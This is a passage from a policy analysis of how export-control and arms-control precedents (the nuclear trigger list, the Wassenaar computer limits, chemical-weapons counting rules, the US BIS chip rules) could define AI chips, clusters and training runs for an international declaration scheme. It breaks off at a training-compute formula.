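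Annex II is derived from the trigger list. According to Reitmann, its drafters based it on Annex B of the suppliers' guidelines, which describes the equipment in detail. British legislation reproduces parts of Annex II in *Extracts from Annex II to the Additional Protocol* and keeps the phrase "especially designed or prepared". The suppliers have since revised their list, so it no longer matches Annex II exactly.

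Annex I covers domestic activities, which an export list would miss. They include making, assembling or upgrading certain equipment for enrichment and reactors, and the state must describe the "scale of operations" at each location, as Mayhew (2023) explains. The state must declare a factory that makes rotor tubes even if the factory never exports any. According to VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), the drafters chose activities at chokepoints in the production of nuclear material so that the IAEA would have more complete information when it planned inspections.

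For AI chips, this is a more useful precedent than the trigger list alone. A few companies make advanced chips and their memory, so states could report each factory's output as well as each export. An international body could compare the total with the number of chips in declared data centres. A large shortfall, after allowing for stored and scrapped chips, would suggest undeclared clusters.

Taiwan's political status would be an obstacle, but nuclear inspections already work around it. Although Taiwan is not an IAEA member, the agency inspects its nuclear sites under older agreements, and Taiwan has accepted the additional protocol's measures. A similar arrangement could cover Taiwan's chip factories if Beijing tolerated it.

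The comparison is weaker after delivery. Engineers rarely move a centrifuge once it is installed in an enrichment plant, so the reported place of use remains informative. A data centre operator can resell its chips, or rent them to a customer abroad without moving them. Neither annex contains a model for reporting what the chips compute.

### Applying the design test to AI hardware

An AI trigger list would need a counterpart to "special fissionable material", an activity or product that the listed equipment is designed for. States could, for example, cover hardware especially designed or prepared for training or running AI models in data centres. If they covered only training, a manufacturer could say that a chip was designed for running models, although most chips that are good at one can do the other.

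This test has an advantage over the criteria for Schedule 1 chemicals. The trigger list covers peaceful items such as power reactors because an item only has to be designed for nuclear work, whether or not that work involves weapons. An AI chip with thousands of lawful uses could likewise be listed if it was designed for AI.

#### Data-centre accelerators

Chips such as the H100 easily pass the "especially designed or prepared" test. The manufacturer builds them with very fast memory, links to neighbouring chips and circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use. It sells them in modules that fit into servers, without sockets for a monitor. But scientists also use them to simulate the weather or molecules, and a strict reading could exclude them for that reason, since dual-use items cannot be "especially designed or prepared" according to the suppliers' account. States could avoid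 this dispute by naming accelerators as examples, as the Zangger Committee did with reactor parts.

#### Gaming cards

A gaming card would fail the test, so the millions of people who own one would not have to declare it. But the card's processor can train AI models, and a buyer who puts thousands of cards in a warehouse has a cluster that the list does not cover. Nvidia has barred most data-centre use in the software licence for its GeForce gaming cards since 2017. The licence is evidence that Nvidia sells the cards for gaming, and it suggests that some customers wanted them for data centres.

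The word "prepared" might narrow the gap. If a workshop fitted gaming cards with more memory and server coolers, it would plausibly have prepared them for AI work, whatever the original designer intended. Cards that a buyer used unaltered would still not be covered. An official could treat an order for 5,000 of them as suspicious, much as the nuclear guidelines treat large orders of centrifuge parts, but internet cafés and computer shops also buy in bulk.

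#### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked beside a processor so data can move between them quickly. AI accelerators are now its main market, but AMD first sold it to gamers in a graphics card in 2015, and Fujitsu used it in the processors of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It would therefore fail a strict design test. It fits the criteria for the nuclear dual-use list better, since it contributes a lot to an AI chip and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it.

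A buyer might try to import the memory inside a harmless product and then remove it. Under the dual-use guidelines, exporters should not use an unlisted product to get around the controls if a listed component is its main element and could feasibly be removed. Governments judge whether a component is the main element by its quantity, value and technical importance. The same rule would cover a server sold with eight accelerators inside.

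#### Networking equipment

The results for networking equipment are mixed. Nvidia designs its NVLink switches to connect its accelerators, so they would pass. But supercomputers used InfiniBand, another fast type of connection, long before the current AI models, and offices everywhere use ordinary Ethernet switches. A company could build a large training cluster with either InfiniBand or Ethernet.

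The trigger list includes pipework especially designed to carry uranium gas between centrifuges, which the guidelines describe as repetitive. The network in a large cluster is similarly repetitive, with thousands of identical switches and cables. An inspector could recognise this pattern on site, but it would not help a customs officer who sees only a single crate.

#### Lithography machines

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the most advanced ones, designs them to print small features accurately. A customer can use the same machine to make phone processors and AI chips, so ASML's design purpose doesn't show which chips the customer will make. A lithography machine, like a flow-forming machine, is a tool for making the item of concern and belongs on a dual-use list with a technical description. Under something like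 Annex I, states could then ask the chip factory how many AI chips it made.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

The United States already applies a purpose test to AI chips. Under a rule BIS issued in October 2023, chips above a performance limit need a licence for export to China and some other countries, whatever they were designed for. Chips in a range below that limit are exempt if they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

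Nvidia's L4, a data-centre card, and its GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, illustrate the effect. They contain versions of the same chip, and the gaming card is faster by Nvidia's published figures. Both fall in the middle range, but the rule covers only the L4. The rule did cover a faster gaming card, the RTX 4090, because it reached the upper limit.

The purpose test let BIS catch the L4 without also catching ordinary gaming cards. A numerical limit alone could not have done this, because any limit low enough to catch the L4 would also have caught those cards. The purpose test also makes evasion more expensive. A manufacturer can't free a data-centre chip in the middle range by making it slightly slower. It would have to stop designing and advertising the chip for data centres, and so lose the customers who pay the most.

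The word "marketed" makes the rule easier to enforce than a test of design alone. Evidence of design intent is mostly in a company's internal documents, which a foreign government is unlikely to see. Advertisements, lists of compatible servers and software licences are public, and a company can hardly deny having published them. The word "designed" is still needed to cover chips that a company makes for its own data centres and never advertises, as Google did with its early AI processors. The exemption applies only to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so evidence of either is enough to bring a chip under the rule.

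Intent is hardest to prove when one chip goes into several products. Nvidia's engineers could honestly say that they designed the chip in the L4 for both games and data centres. BIS would then have to decide whether the purpose of the chip or of the finished card matters. Workstation cards are also hard to classify, because companies sell them for engineers' desktop computers but many fit in a server. A manufacturer could remove "data centre" from its website while customers kept using the cards in data centres. The rule also doesn't specify whose marketing counts. A reseller might advertise racks of gaming cards to AI companies without the manufacturer's approval.

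An international agreement would add a conflict of interest, because each government would judge the purpose of chips made by its own companies. China might accept that a Huawei chip was for industrial machinery while the United States called it an AI accelerator. The Zangger Committee faced the same problem with reactor builders, and dealt with it by agreeing on detailed examples that left less to each government's judgement. Chip designers release new products every year or two, so examples for AI would need to be added more often.

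States need the design test mainly for factory and export reports, when nobody yet knows what a buyer will do with the chips. For a data centre that is already running, states could follow the approach to graphite and count any chips that are there for AI work. The owner of 5,000 gaming cards used to train a model would then have to declare them, even though the manufacturer designed and sold them for games.

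## Wassenaar lists: items defined by technical performance

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, exporters calculate a computer's speed with an agreed formula, and the computer needs an export licence if the result exceeds an agreed limit, regardless of what it was designed for. The United States has applied a similar rule to AI chips since 2022. Within about a month of the rule's introduction, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip that came just under one of the limits.

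### The three tiers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) sorts dual-use items into nine categories, including electronics, computers, sensors and lasers, and aerospace. Each category has separate headings for equipment, production and test equipment, materials, software, and technology (know-how such as designs and instructions). Most entries define items by numerical thresholds. Detonating cord, for example, is listed if it holds more than 64 grams of explosive per metre. Some entries also depend on the designer's purpose, so the Wassenaar list differs from the nuclear lists only in emphasis. Members agreed on a newer version in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page.

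All these items form the basic list. Some of them are also on the Sensitive List, and some of those are on the Very Sensitive List. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) give a test for each tier. An item qualifies for the basic list if it is a major or key element in making, using or improving military capabilities. Sensitive items must relate directly to advanced conventional capabilities, and their spread must significantly threaten the arrangement's aims. Very Sensitive items must be essential to the most advanced capabilities. Radar-absorbing materials are on the Sensitive List, and the UK Government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) marks certain infrared detectors for spacecraft as Very Sensitive.

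Members report more about the higher tiers. The duties below were in force when the secretariat compiled the *Basic Documents*, and they apply only to exports to countries outside the arrangement.

| What members report | Basic list | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Licences refused | Totals, twice a year | Each refusal, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60 |
| Licences issued or transfers made | Nothing | Totals, twice a year |
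| Approval of a sale that another member refused in the past three years | Nothing | Each approval, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60 |

The Very Sensitive List adds no further reports. Members promise "extreme vigilance" when they license those items, but each decides what that means.

Reports of refusals contain more detail than reports of sales. When a member refuses to export a Sensitive item, it tells the others the buyer's name and address, any agents involved, the stated use and the reason for refusing. When it approves a sale, it reports only the item, the quantity and the destination country. Other members might learn that twenty sonar sets went to a certain country, but not whether its navy or an oil company bought them. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an archived US Commerce Department web page, describes an American commitment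 to go somewhat further and share as much information as possible about exports of Sensitive items to non-members.

Members took fast computers off the Sensitive List in 2002, so they now report only the computer sales they refuse. If they treated AI chips the same way, a member could license 100,000 of them to a buyer outside the arrangement without reporting the sale. A declaration scheme would need reports of approved sales, because the chips sold are the ones that can train a model. Moving AI chips to the Sensitive List would produce twice-yearly totals for each country. However, the criteria for that list exclude "general commercially applied materials or components", and a manufacturer could reasonably argue that its AI chips fit that description.

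### How members choose items

To decide whether a militarily important item belongs on the basic list, members consider whether buyers can get it from countries outside the arrangement, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can write a "clear and objective specification" of it. They normally leave out anything another regime already controls.

AI chips meet these criteria fairly well. Huawei and other Chinese companies design them outside the arrangement, but have so far produced fewer and slower chips than Nvidia. A handful of factories make the advanced chips, which helps governments control exports, although a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase. Manufacturers publish the speed of each model, so a clear specification looks easy to write.

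Foreign availability would matter less for a declaration than for an export control. A state achieves little by refusing to sell a chip that its customer can buy elsewhere, but it still learns something if the purchase is reported, provided the customer's government has joined the agreement.

In the Oxford thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) argues that export controls assume governments can know whom to direct them against, can control transfers and can define the items. This view has always competed with one that treats technology mainly as something to sell. A published limit has some appeal for both camps, because officials can enforce it and a company can check its own product without asking them. But it only helps if the number measures something that matters, and the history of computer controls shows that a good measure can easily become a poor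 one.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

Wassenaar's list covers digital computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops (WT). One WT is a trillion adjusted operations per second. For a computer with $n$ processors,

$$\text{APP} = W_1R_1 + W_2R_2 + \dots + W_nR_n.$$

$R$ is a processor's peak speed in adding and multiplying floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. The exporter calculates it by dividing the number of operations per clock cycle by the length of the cycle. The weight $W$ is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor.

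Take a server with two ordinary processors, each with 64 cores that run at 3 billion cycles per second. If a core performs 32 of these operations per cycle, then for each processor

$$R = 64 \times 32 \times 3 \times 10^9 \approx 6.1 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

The server's APP is $0.3 \times 6.1 + 0.3 \times 6.1 \approx 3.7$ WT, about one-nineteenth of the limit.

Exporters can obtain this result without running a test because $R$ is a theoretical maximum. If a manual or brochure claims that a processor can perform several operations at once, the exporter must count it as doing so. A company that exaggerates in its advertising could therefore need a licence.

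Members require a licence for software and technology to develop or produce computers above 24 WT, about a third of the 70 WT limit for the computers themselves. The entry for computers also covers boards made to combine processors into a computer above 70 WT, so exporters can't avoid the control by shipping the boards separately.

#### What it replaced, and how the limit rose

Until the mid-2000s, members used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which counted millions of theoretical operations per second. CTP covered integer as well as floating-point arithmetic and gave partial credit for shorter numbers. It multiplied the speed at each bit length $b$ by

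$$L = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{b}{96},$$

which is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit ones. The rules for combining processors were also more complicated. APP was much simpler, but it counted nothing shorter than 64 bits.

The first APP limit was 0.75 WT, which the server above would exceed almost fivefold. Members agreed to raise it in December 2009, according to an American rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The new limit was 1.5 WT, and later increases brought it to 29 WT. Members revised the list again in December 2021, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the last of those changes into American rules in 2023. The 2022 Wassenaar list has the present limit of 70 WT, which Britain still used in December 2025.

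The limit has risen 93-fold since APP came into use. Computers rated at 1 WT still had military uses, but they became ordinary office equipment that members could no longer hope to control, so members kept raising the limit to cover only unusually fast machines.

### Why 64-bit speed ranks AI chips badly

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, while a 16-bit number holds about three. Engineers who simulate a warhead or the airflow over a wing often need the extra digits, because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. A little rounding error does not usually change the outcome of training an AI model, because the software makes many small adjustments, each based on a noisy sample of the data. Chip designers take advantage of this tolerance by fitting many more low-precision circuits into the same area of silicon.

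An H100 performs at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion 16-bit operations. Under a strict reading of the definition, it is not a vector processor, because a vector processor must have registers that hold at least 64 numbers and Nvidia's chips work in groups of 32. This gives it an APP of $0.3 \times 67 \approx 20$ WT. With the higher weight for vector processors, its APP would be 60 WT, still below the limit.

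Nvidia's B300, which went on sale in 2025, shows how misleading this can be. It is more than twice as fast as the H100 at 16 bits and faster still at 4 bits. Nvidia made room for this extra speed partly by removing most of the 64-bit circuits, which leaves about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The B300's APP is therefore about 0.4 WT, a fiftieth of the H100's, and a chip with no 64-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero. A server with eight H100s would exceed 70 WT if the chips count as sharing memory, but one with eight B300s would reach only about 3 WT, less than the ordinary server in the worked example.

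The weights cause a smaller problem. AMD's MI300X, an AI chip that can perform about 163 trillion 64-bit operations per second, has an APP of 49 WT if it is not a vector processor and 147 WT if it is. Whether it needs a licence under the computer entry therefore depends on the definition of a vector processor, which was drafted with older supercomputers in mind.

Wassenaar's entries for "neural computers" and "systolic array computers" do not fill the gap, despite their names. The first covers neural computers at any speed, but defines them by hardware that can change the number and strength of connections between its components. An H100 stores a model's connections as numbers in memory, and its wiring does not change. Some AI chips do use systolic arrays, which are grids of simple circuits that pass data to their neighbours, but the second entry requires the user to control the flow of data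 at the level of individual logic gates. The drafters were trying to anticipate unusual designs, but the AI industry came to rely on chips that do ordinary arithmetic very fast.

### Total Processing Performance and performance density

The United States adopted its own measure for AI chips outside Wassenaar, where Russia could have blocked it. Other governments have also acted without the group. In November 2025 the EU added items, numbered as a "500" series, that no multilateral regime had agreed on, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Britain uses similar numbers, and its entry 4A507 covers any computer that contains certain chips. With this kind of entry, nobody has to work out the whole machine's speed.

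BIS defines Total Processing Performance (TPP) as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times b.$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so it counts as two operations. The other factor, $b$, is the bit length of the numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse data, where the chip skips zeros.

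Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon made with fairly modern processes counts towards the area, so a manufacturer can't lower the figure by attaching a large, cheap piece of silicon made with an older process.

An A100 has a TPP of $312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$ and a density of $4{,}992 / 826 \approx 6.0$. The table compares it with two newer chips, using Nvidia's published speeds. Nvidia has not given an exact area for the B300, which consists of two large pieces of silicon, so its density is calculated from an assumed 800 square millimetres for each.

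| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 19.5 | 67 | About 1.3 |
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 312 | 989 | About 2,250 |
| APP at a weight of 0.3 | 5.9 WT | 20 WT | About 0.4 WT |
| TPP | 4,992 | About 15,800 | About 54,000 |
| Area, square millimetres | 826 | 814 | About 1,600 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19 | About 34 |

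TPP ranks the chips as an AI developer would. Multiplying by the bit length also stops a manufacturer from seeming to double a chip's performance by halving the length of the numbers. On the H100, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit, so both give the same TPP. The B300's figure comes from its 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running finished models better than training them. At 8 or 16 bits, the product would be about 36,000, so TPP overstates the B300's speed advantage in most training.

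### Chips made to fit the limits

#### The A800 and H800

The American rule of October 2022 used the same product of speed and bit length, though it did not yet use the name. A chip needed a licence for export to China if the product was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The second limit made some sense, because chips that train a large model together must constantly share their results.

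An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and exchanges exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS had evidently based both limits on it. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold the H800, a version of the H100 with links slower than the original's 900 gigabytes per second. Both the A800 and the H800 were legal to export to China without a licence. The rule also covered any chip that someone could program to exceed the limits, but Nvidia said the A800 could not be programmed to do so.

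The H800's link speed was just below the limit, and the slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers partly made up for the slower links by having the chips calculate while they exchanged data. The training run used roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

#### The 2023 rule and the H20

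In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on link speed and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. It also added a performance density threshold to stop companies from dividing a fast chip into several small ones and connecting them. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls in the upper tier of controls if its density is at least 5.92.

Suppose Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal parts. Each would have a TPP of about 4,000, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19, so it would need a licence. If Nvidia cut the chip into ten equal parts, each would have a TPP just below 1,600 and would not need a licence. A buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would be considerably more expensive, slower and less power-efficient.

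A second tier covers data-centre chips that are somewhat slower or less dense, subject to the "designed or marketed" test. The tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It fell short of the first condition by about 1% on TPP and the second by about 9% on density.

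The H20 calculates at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, so the new limits did make it a much weaker chip for training. But its memory is faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed often limits text generation more than arithmetic does, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Neither TPP nor density includes memory, so neither reflects the H20's ability to match or beat the H100 at this work.

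#### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) framework, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. It used total processing performance (TPP) to limit the quantity of chips exported as well as to classify them. Most countries would have had a limit of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with each chip counting toward the limit in proportion to its performance. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it.

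In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The requirement also covered any chip with the same memory or link speed. Within months the government changed its mind and agreed to license the H20.

A January 2026 rule then added memory speed to the regulations. American officials now consider applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of refusal. The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100's, and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just inside, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000. BIS seems to have set the limits to allow chips that the government was already willing to sell, much as it had set the 2022 limits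 to catch a chip that the government wanted to block. The exporter must also have an independent laboratory in the United States confirm the chip's specifications, which Wassenaar does not require for computers.

#### When a product just below the limit is harmless

A limit can serve its purpose even when manufacturers design products to stay just within it. The British list exempts some heat-sensing cameras that record no more than nine frames per second, and manufacturers sell many cameras at exactly that rate. Nine frames are enough to find a leak in a roof but presumably too few to aim well at a moving target, so the manufacturers have removed roughly the ability that worried governments. Nvidia's cut to the H20's arithmetic speed had a similar effect on training, but its slowing of the A800's links did not.

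A performance limit also means little if the buyer can remove it. The same British list has a nuclear entry for frequency changers, devices that can control the speed of centrifuge motors. The entry exempts a device that software or hardware keeps below the listed performance, but only if removing the restriction requires returning the device to the manufacturer or using a program, key or code that is itself on the list. States could apply a similar rule to AI chips that a manufacturer has slowed down, counting a chip at its reduced speed only if no one but the manufacturer could restore its full speed.

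### Defining a chip for a declaration

The American experience applies only partly to declarations, because declaring a chip burdens its buyer far less than being refused a licence. Nvidia stood to lose much of its Chinese business if it had no chip below the limits, but it would be unlikely to redesign a chip just to spare customers from having to make a declaration. The concern would be customers who wanted to avoid declaring a cluster, because they would look for capable chips that fell outside the definition.

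#### A performance limit

States could, for example, declare every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. A manufacturer could check a new product against this threshold on the day it was ready, and the threshold would cover chips from companies that did not exist when states agreed on it. It would also cover chips that Google or Amazon designed for their own data centres and never sold.

The weakness of a performance limit is that it ignores chips just below it. A data centre could hold a million chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,790 and declare nothing. The choice of measure matters even more than the number. A limit on TPP would miss the H20, which has fast memory, and a limit on memory speed would miss a chip with slow memory and fast arithmetic. States could require a declaration if a chip passed either limit. That would cover more chips with ordinary uses, but it would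 do less harm than in an export rule because the duty is only to report them.

#### A list of names

A list of chip models would be easiest for a customs officer, who would only have to read a label. It would also settle arguments about borderline chips such as the MI300X, since states would decide each case once and record the result. Chemical schedules work partly this way, listing both named substances and broader families of chemicals.

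However, a list of chip names goes out of date quickly. The A800 was a slightly altered A100 with a new name, and a list drawn up in October 2022 would not have included it. States could add "and any chip with similar performance", but they would then need a performance limit to decide what was similar. A list would also reveal little about chips that a company makes only for its own use, unless its government reported them.

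#### H100-equivalents

The third option is to count each chip in proportion to its performance, as the withdrawn American framework did with TPP and as the MIRI draft does with H100-equivalents. Measured by TPP, an A100 would count as about 0.3 of an H100. A chip 1% slower would count 1% less, so nobody would gain much by designing a chip just below a limit. The only remaining cutoff would be the total performance at which a cluster had to be declared.

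But an H100-equivalent is a unit of something, and states would have to say what. The H100 itself comes in several versions, and the one that fits into an ordinary server slot has only about three-quarters of the speed of the main one. For other chips the differences are much larger:

| Basis of comparison | One B300 | One H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| TPP | 3.4 | 0.15 |
| Memory speed | 2.4 | 1.2 |

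A data centre with 10,000 H20s would have 1,500 H100-equivalents by TPP and 12,000 by memory speed. Six B300s would count as 14 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed, which is below the MIRI draft's registration limit of 16, but as 20 by TPP, which is above it. For an agreement about training, 16-bit speed seems the best of these measures at present, although developers are already moving some training to 8 bits and below. An agreement that also covered running models would need to consider memory.

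States would also need to set a minimum performance for a chip to count, or every phone would count as a tiny fraction of an H100. Gaming cards would be the hardest to leave out. The RTX 4090 counts as a third of an H100 on TPP, so 48 of them would equal 16 H100s.

#### A formula with an agreed table

The three methods work better together. States could agree on a formula for H100-equivalents and publish a table with the value of every chip they had assessed. Border officers and data centre operators would use the table. If a chip was not yet in it, the manufacturer would apply the formula and report the result before the first sale, so a new chip like the A800 would count from the start. Nuclear inspectors already use a similar unit, the effective kilogram, which weights uranium by its enrichment.

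The effective kilogram has lasted because the physics of uranium does not change, but the formula for chips would need a review whenever developers began to train with a new number format or to depend on a different part of the hardware. Changing the formula would alter every existing declaration, perhaps by a factor of two or three, and states whose declared compute rose might object. States could avoid most of this by declaring how many chips of each model they have and letting the international body convert those counts into compute. The body could then recalculate old declarations under a new formula without asking states to file again.

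It would still depend on manufacturers for the speeds. An inspector could check a declared speed by running a test program on a few chips. A result above the declared peak would prove the declaration wrong, but a lower one would prove little, because real programs never reach the peak and a manufacturer that wanted to hide a chip's full speed could supply software that slowed the test.

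## Counting rules for clusters and training runs

Once states have agreed how many H100s each chip counts as, they still have to decide which chips to add together. Suppose they require a declaration above 1,000 H100-equivalents. A company with 400 in each of three neighbouring buildings would have to declare them if the rule counts the whole site, but not if it counts each building separately. A threshold for training runs also needs a period, because a developer may train a model for three months, release it and resume training a year later. A threshold therefore means little unless the text also defines the unit, the period and the method of adding up.

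### Plants, years and mixtures

The Chemical Weapons Convention distinguishes between a plant and a plant site. In the UK government's guidance on Schedule 3 chemicals, a plant is a fairly self-contained building or area with its own production equipment. A plant site is one or more plants in one place "under one operational control", with shared offices, utilities and warehouses.

The guidance gives two examples of how to apply the 30-tonne declaration threshold. In one, three plants on a site expect to make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes of a chemical. The total is 21 tonnes, so the company declares nothing. In the other, the plants expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes. The total is 40 tonnes, and the company must fill in a separate record for each plant, even the one that makes only 5 tonnes.

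The treaty is less clear. The text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires states to declare sites with "one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes. Britain adds the plants' output together, but another government could read the phrase as requiring at least one plant that made more than 30 tonnes by itself. The 21-tonne site need not be declared under either reading. The 40-tonne site must be declared in Britain, but not where a government counts plant by plant. The treaty's inspection threshold avoids this problem because it is set at 200 tonnes "aggregate". Britain does not add plants together in every case, since its guidance defines a declarable Schedule 2 plant by what that plant alone makes, processes or consumes. An AI agreement could prevent the dispute by adding words such as "in total across the site".

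The three-year look-back for Schedule 2 chemicals compares each year's amount with the threshold separately. A site that makes 0.9 tonnes of a precursor every year never reaches the 1-tonne threshold, although it makes 3.6 tonnes in four years.

A similar look-back would suit clusters. A data centre that passed the threshold last year would stay on the register even if its owner then moved half the chips out, and inspectors could ask where they went. States would also have to specify whether a site reports the number of chips it holds on a fixed date or the highest number it held during the year.

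Counting a training run's operations by calendar year would be a mistake. A developer might perform $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations between October and December and the same number between January and March. The finished model would have taken $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU threshold, although neither year's total is. A chemical plant's customers use up most of what it makes, but a model retains the effect of its earlier training, so the operations have to be added up until training ends.

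The third chemical rule deals with mixtures. The Convention generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a listed chemical, unless the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it pose a risk. In Britain, a Schedule 3 mixture counts only if the concentration exceeds 30% at some point in the operation. A site that makes 40 tonnes of the chemical in 100 tonnes of a 40% mixture must therefore declare it, while a site that makes the same amount in 200 tonnes of a 20% mixture could have nothing to declare.

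Some data centres similarly hold a few AI chips among many ordinary processors. An exemption based on the AI chips' share would be hard to justify, because an operator can assign a job to those chips without anything like the distillation needed to separate a chemical from a mixture. States should therefore count the AI chips regardless of what other processors are present. The MIRI draft asks states to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated processors, because mixing them could make it harder to check how the AI chips are used. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledge that this is not strictly necessary and may cause more inconvenience than it saves.

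### What makes chips a cluster

To declare clusters, states would have to define when separate chips count as one cluster. They could base the definition on location, ownership or network speed. The table applies each possible definition to three common arrangements.

| Definition | Campus of several buildings | Cloud provider with many tenants | Linked sites in two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: chips on the same site | One cluster, if "site" means the campus | One cluster at each site, however many tenants use it | Two clusters |
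| Ownership: chips that belong to one company | One cluster, if one company owns all the chips | One cluster made up of all the provider's chips worldwide | One cluster, if one company owns both sites |
| Network speed: chips linked above an agreed speed | One cluster, if the links between buildings are fast enough | Depends on how the provider has set up its network | One cluster, if the link is fast enough |

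#### The campus

The chemical definition of a site works well for a campus with a single operator. Buildings that share that operator, a power supply and a cooling system would form one site, so three buildings with 400 chips each would count as 1,200 chips. The definition works less well when different companies run neighbouring buildings, because "one operational control" would divide the campus into several sites even if a fast network joined the buildings. States could count those buildings together whenever their chips work on the same computation.

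#### The cloud provider

Suppose a provider keeps 20,000 chips in one data centre and rents 400 to each of 50 customers. The chips form one large cluster if they are counted by location or ownership. If the rule instead counted the chips each customer controls, no customer would pass the threshold of 1,000 and nobody would have to declare anything, even though the provider could assign all 20,000 chips to a single customer the following week.

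The provider should declare the cluster, since it knows how many chips it has and how they connect. It may not know what its customers compute, so the customer should declare a training run. The provider could also report which customers rented more than a certain amount of capacity, and the government could compare that report with the customers' declarations.

The MIRI draft would separate ownership from location even further. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely while still owning them. A register organised by owner would then contain dozens of entries for the same building.

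#### Linked sites in two countries

Suppose a company has 600 chips in each of two countries and trains one model on all of them. Under a location rule, neither site reaches the 1,000-chip threshold, so neither government has a cluster to declare. An ownership rule gives a total of 1,200 chips but does not determine which government should report them. The company's home state might be a third country that hosts none of the chips.

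Network speed looks like the most natural test, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results, but the speed they need depends on the training method. President Biden's 2023 order covered machines in a single data centre with connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, so two linked data centres would have counted separately. If the speed test also covered long-distance links, the two centres would count as one. But developers have already trained models on chips with slower links, so a limit based on today's methods could soon treat sites training the same model as separate.

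An agreement could instead count sites together when they work on the same computations. Each state would declare the chips on its territory and name any linked site abroad, and states would apply the threshold to the combined number of chips. The state where the developer is based would declare the training run. Each government would have the authority to carry out its reporting duties, but both host governments would have to require even small sites to disclose their links.

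Location is the best starting point for defining a cluster because inspectors can visit a place. Ownership is useful mainly for deciding who files the declaration. Network speed could help define a cluster, but it could also be restricted directly. *Article VII*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, would let the international agency limit the speed of connections between chips to make it easier to tell permitted inference from prohibited training. The agency would then set the speed itself instead of having to guess which speed makes a cluster.

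### Where a training run begins and ends

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed counting rule in use. They do not bind developers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

The guidelines count by model. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first long stage of training, in which it learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. Anything the same developer later does to the model, even after release, is part of that lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers copy, merge and retrain models so often that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

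The approach matters when one base model leads to several products. Suppose a company spends $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on pre-training, then makes a coding version and a medical version, each with a further $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If the versions count as separate models, each totals $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. If they count as part of one model's lifecycle, as the guidelines suggest, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the company must notify the Commission.

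One drawback is that the total can keep growing for as long as the developer works on the model, so monthly updates could take it over the threshold two years after release. The Commission therefore tells developers to estimate the total before pre-training starts and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring the total.

An international agreement that requires notice before training could use both units. Before each large run, the developer would report the planned compute and the running total for the model. A run would be any continuous programme of training for one model, and a pause for repairs would not end it.

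### Two ways to estimate training compute

#### From the model and its data

For many large language models, training compute is approximately

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D.$$

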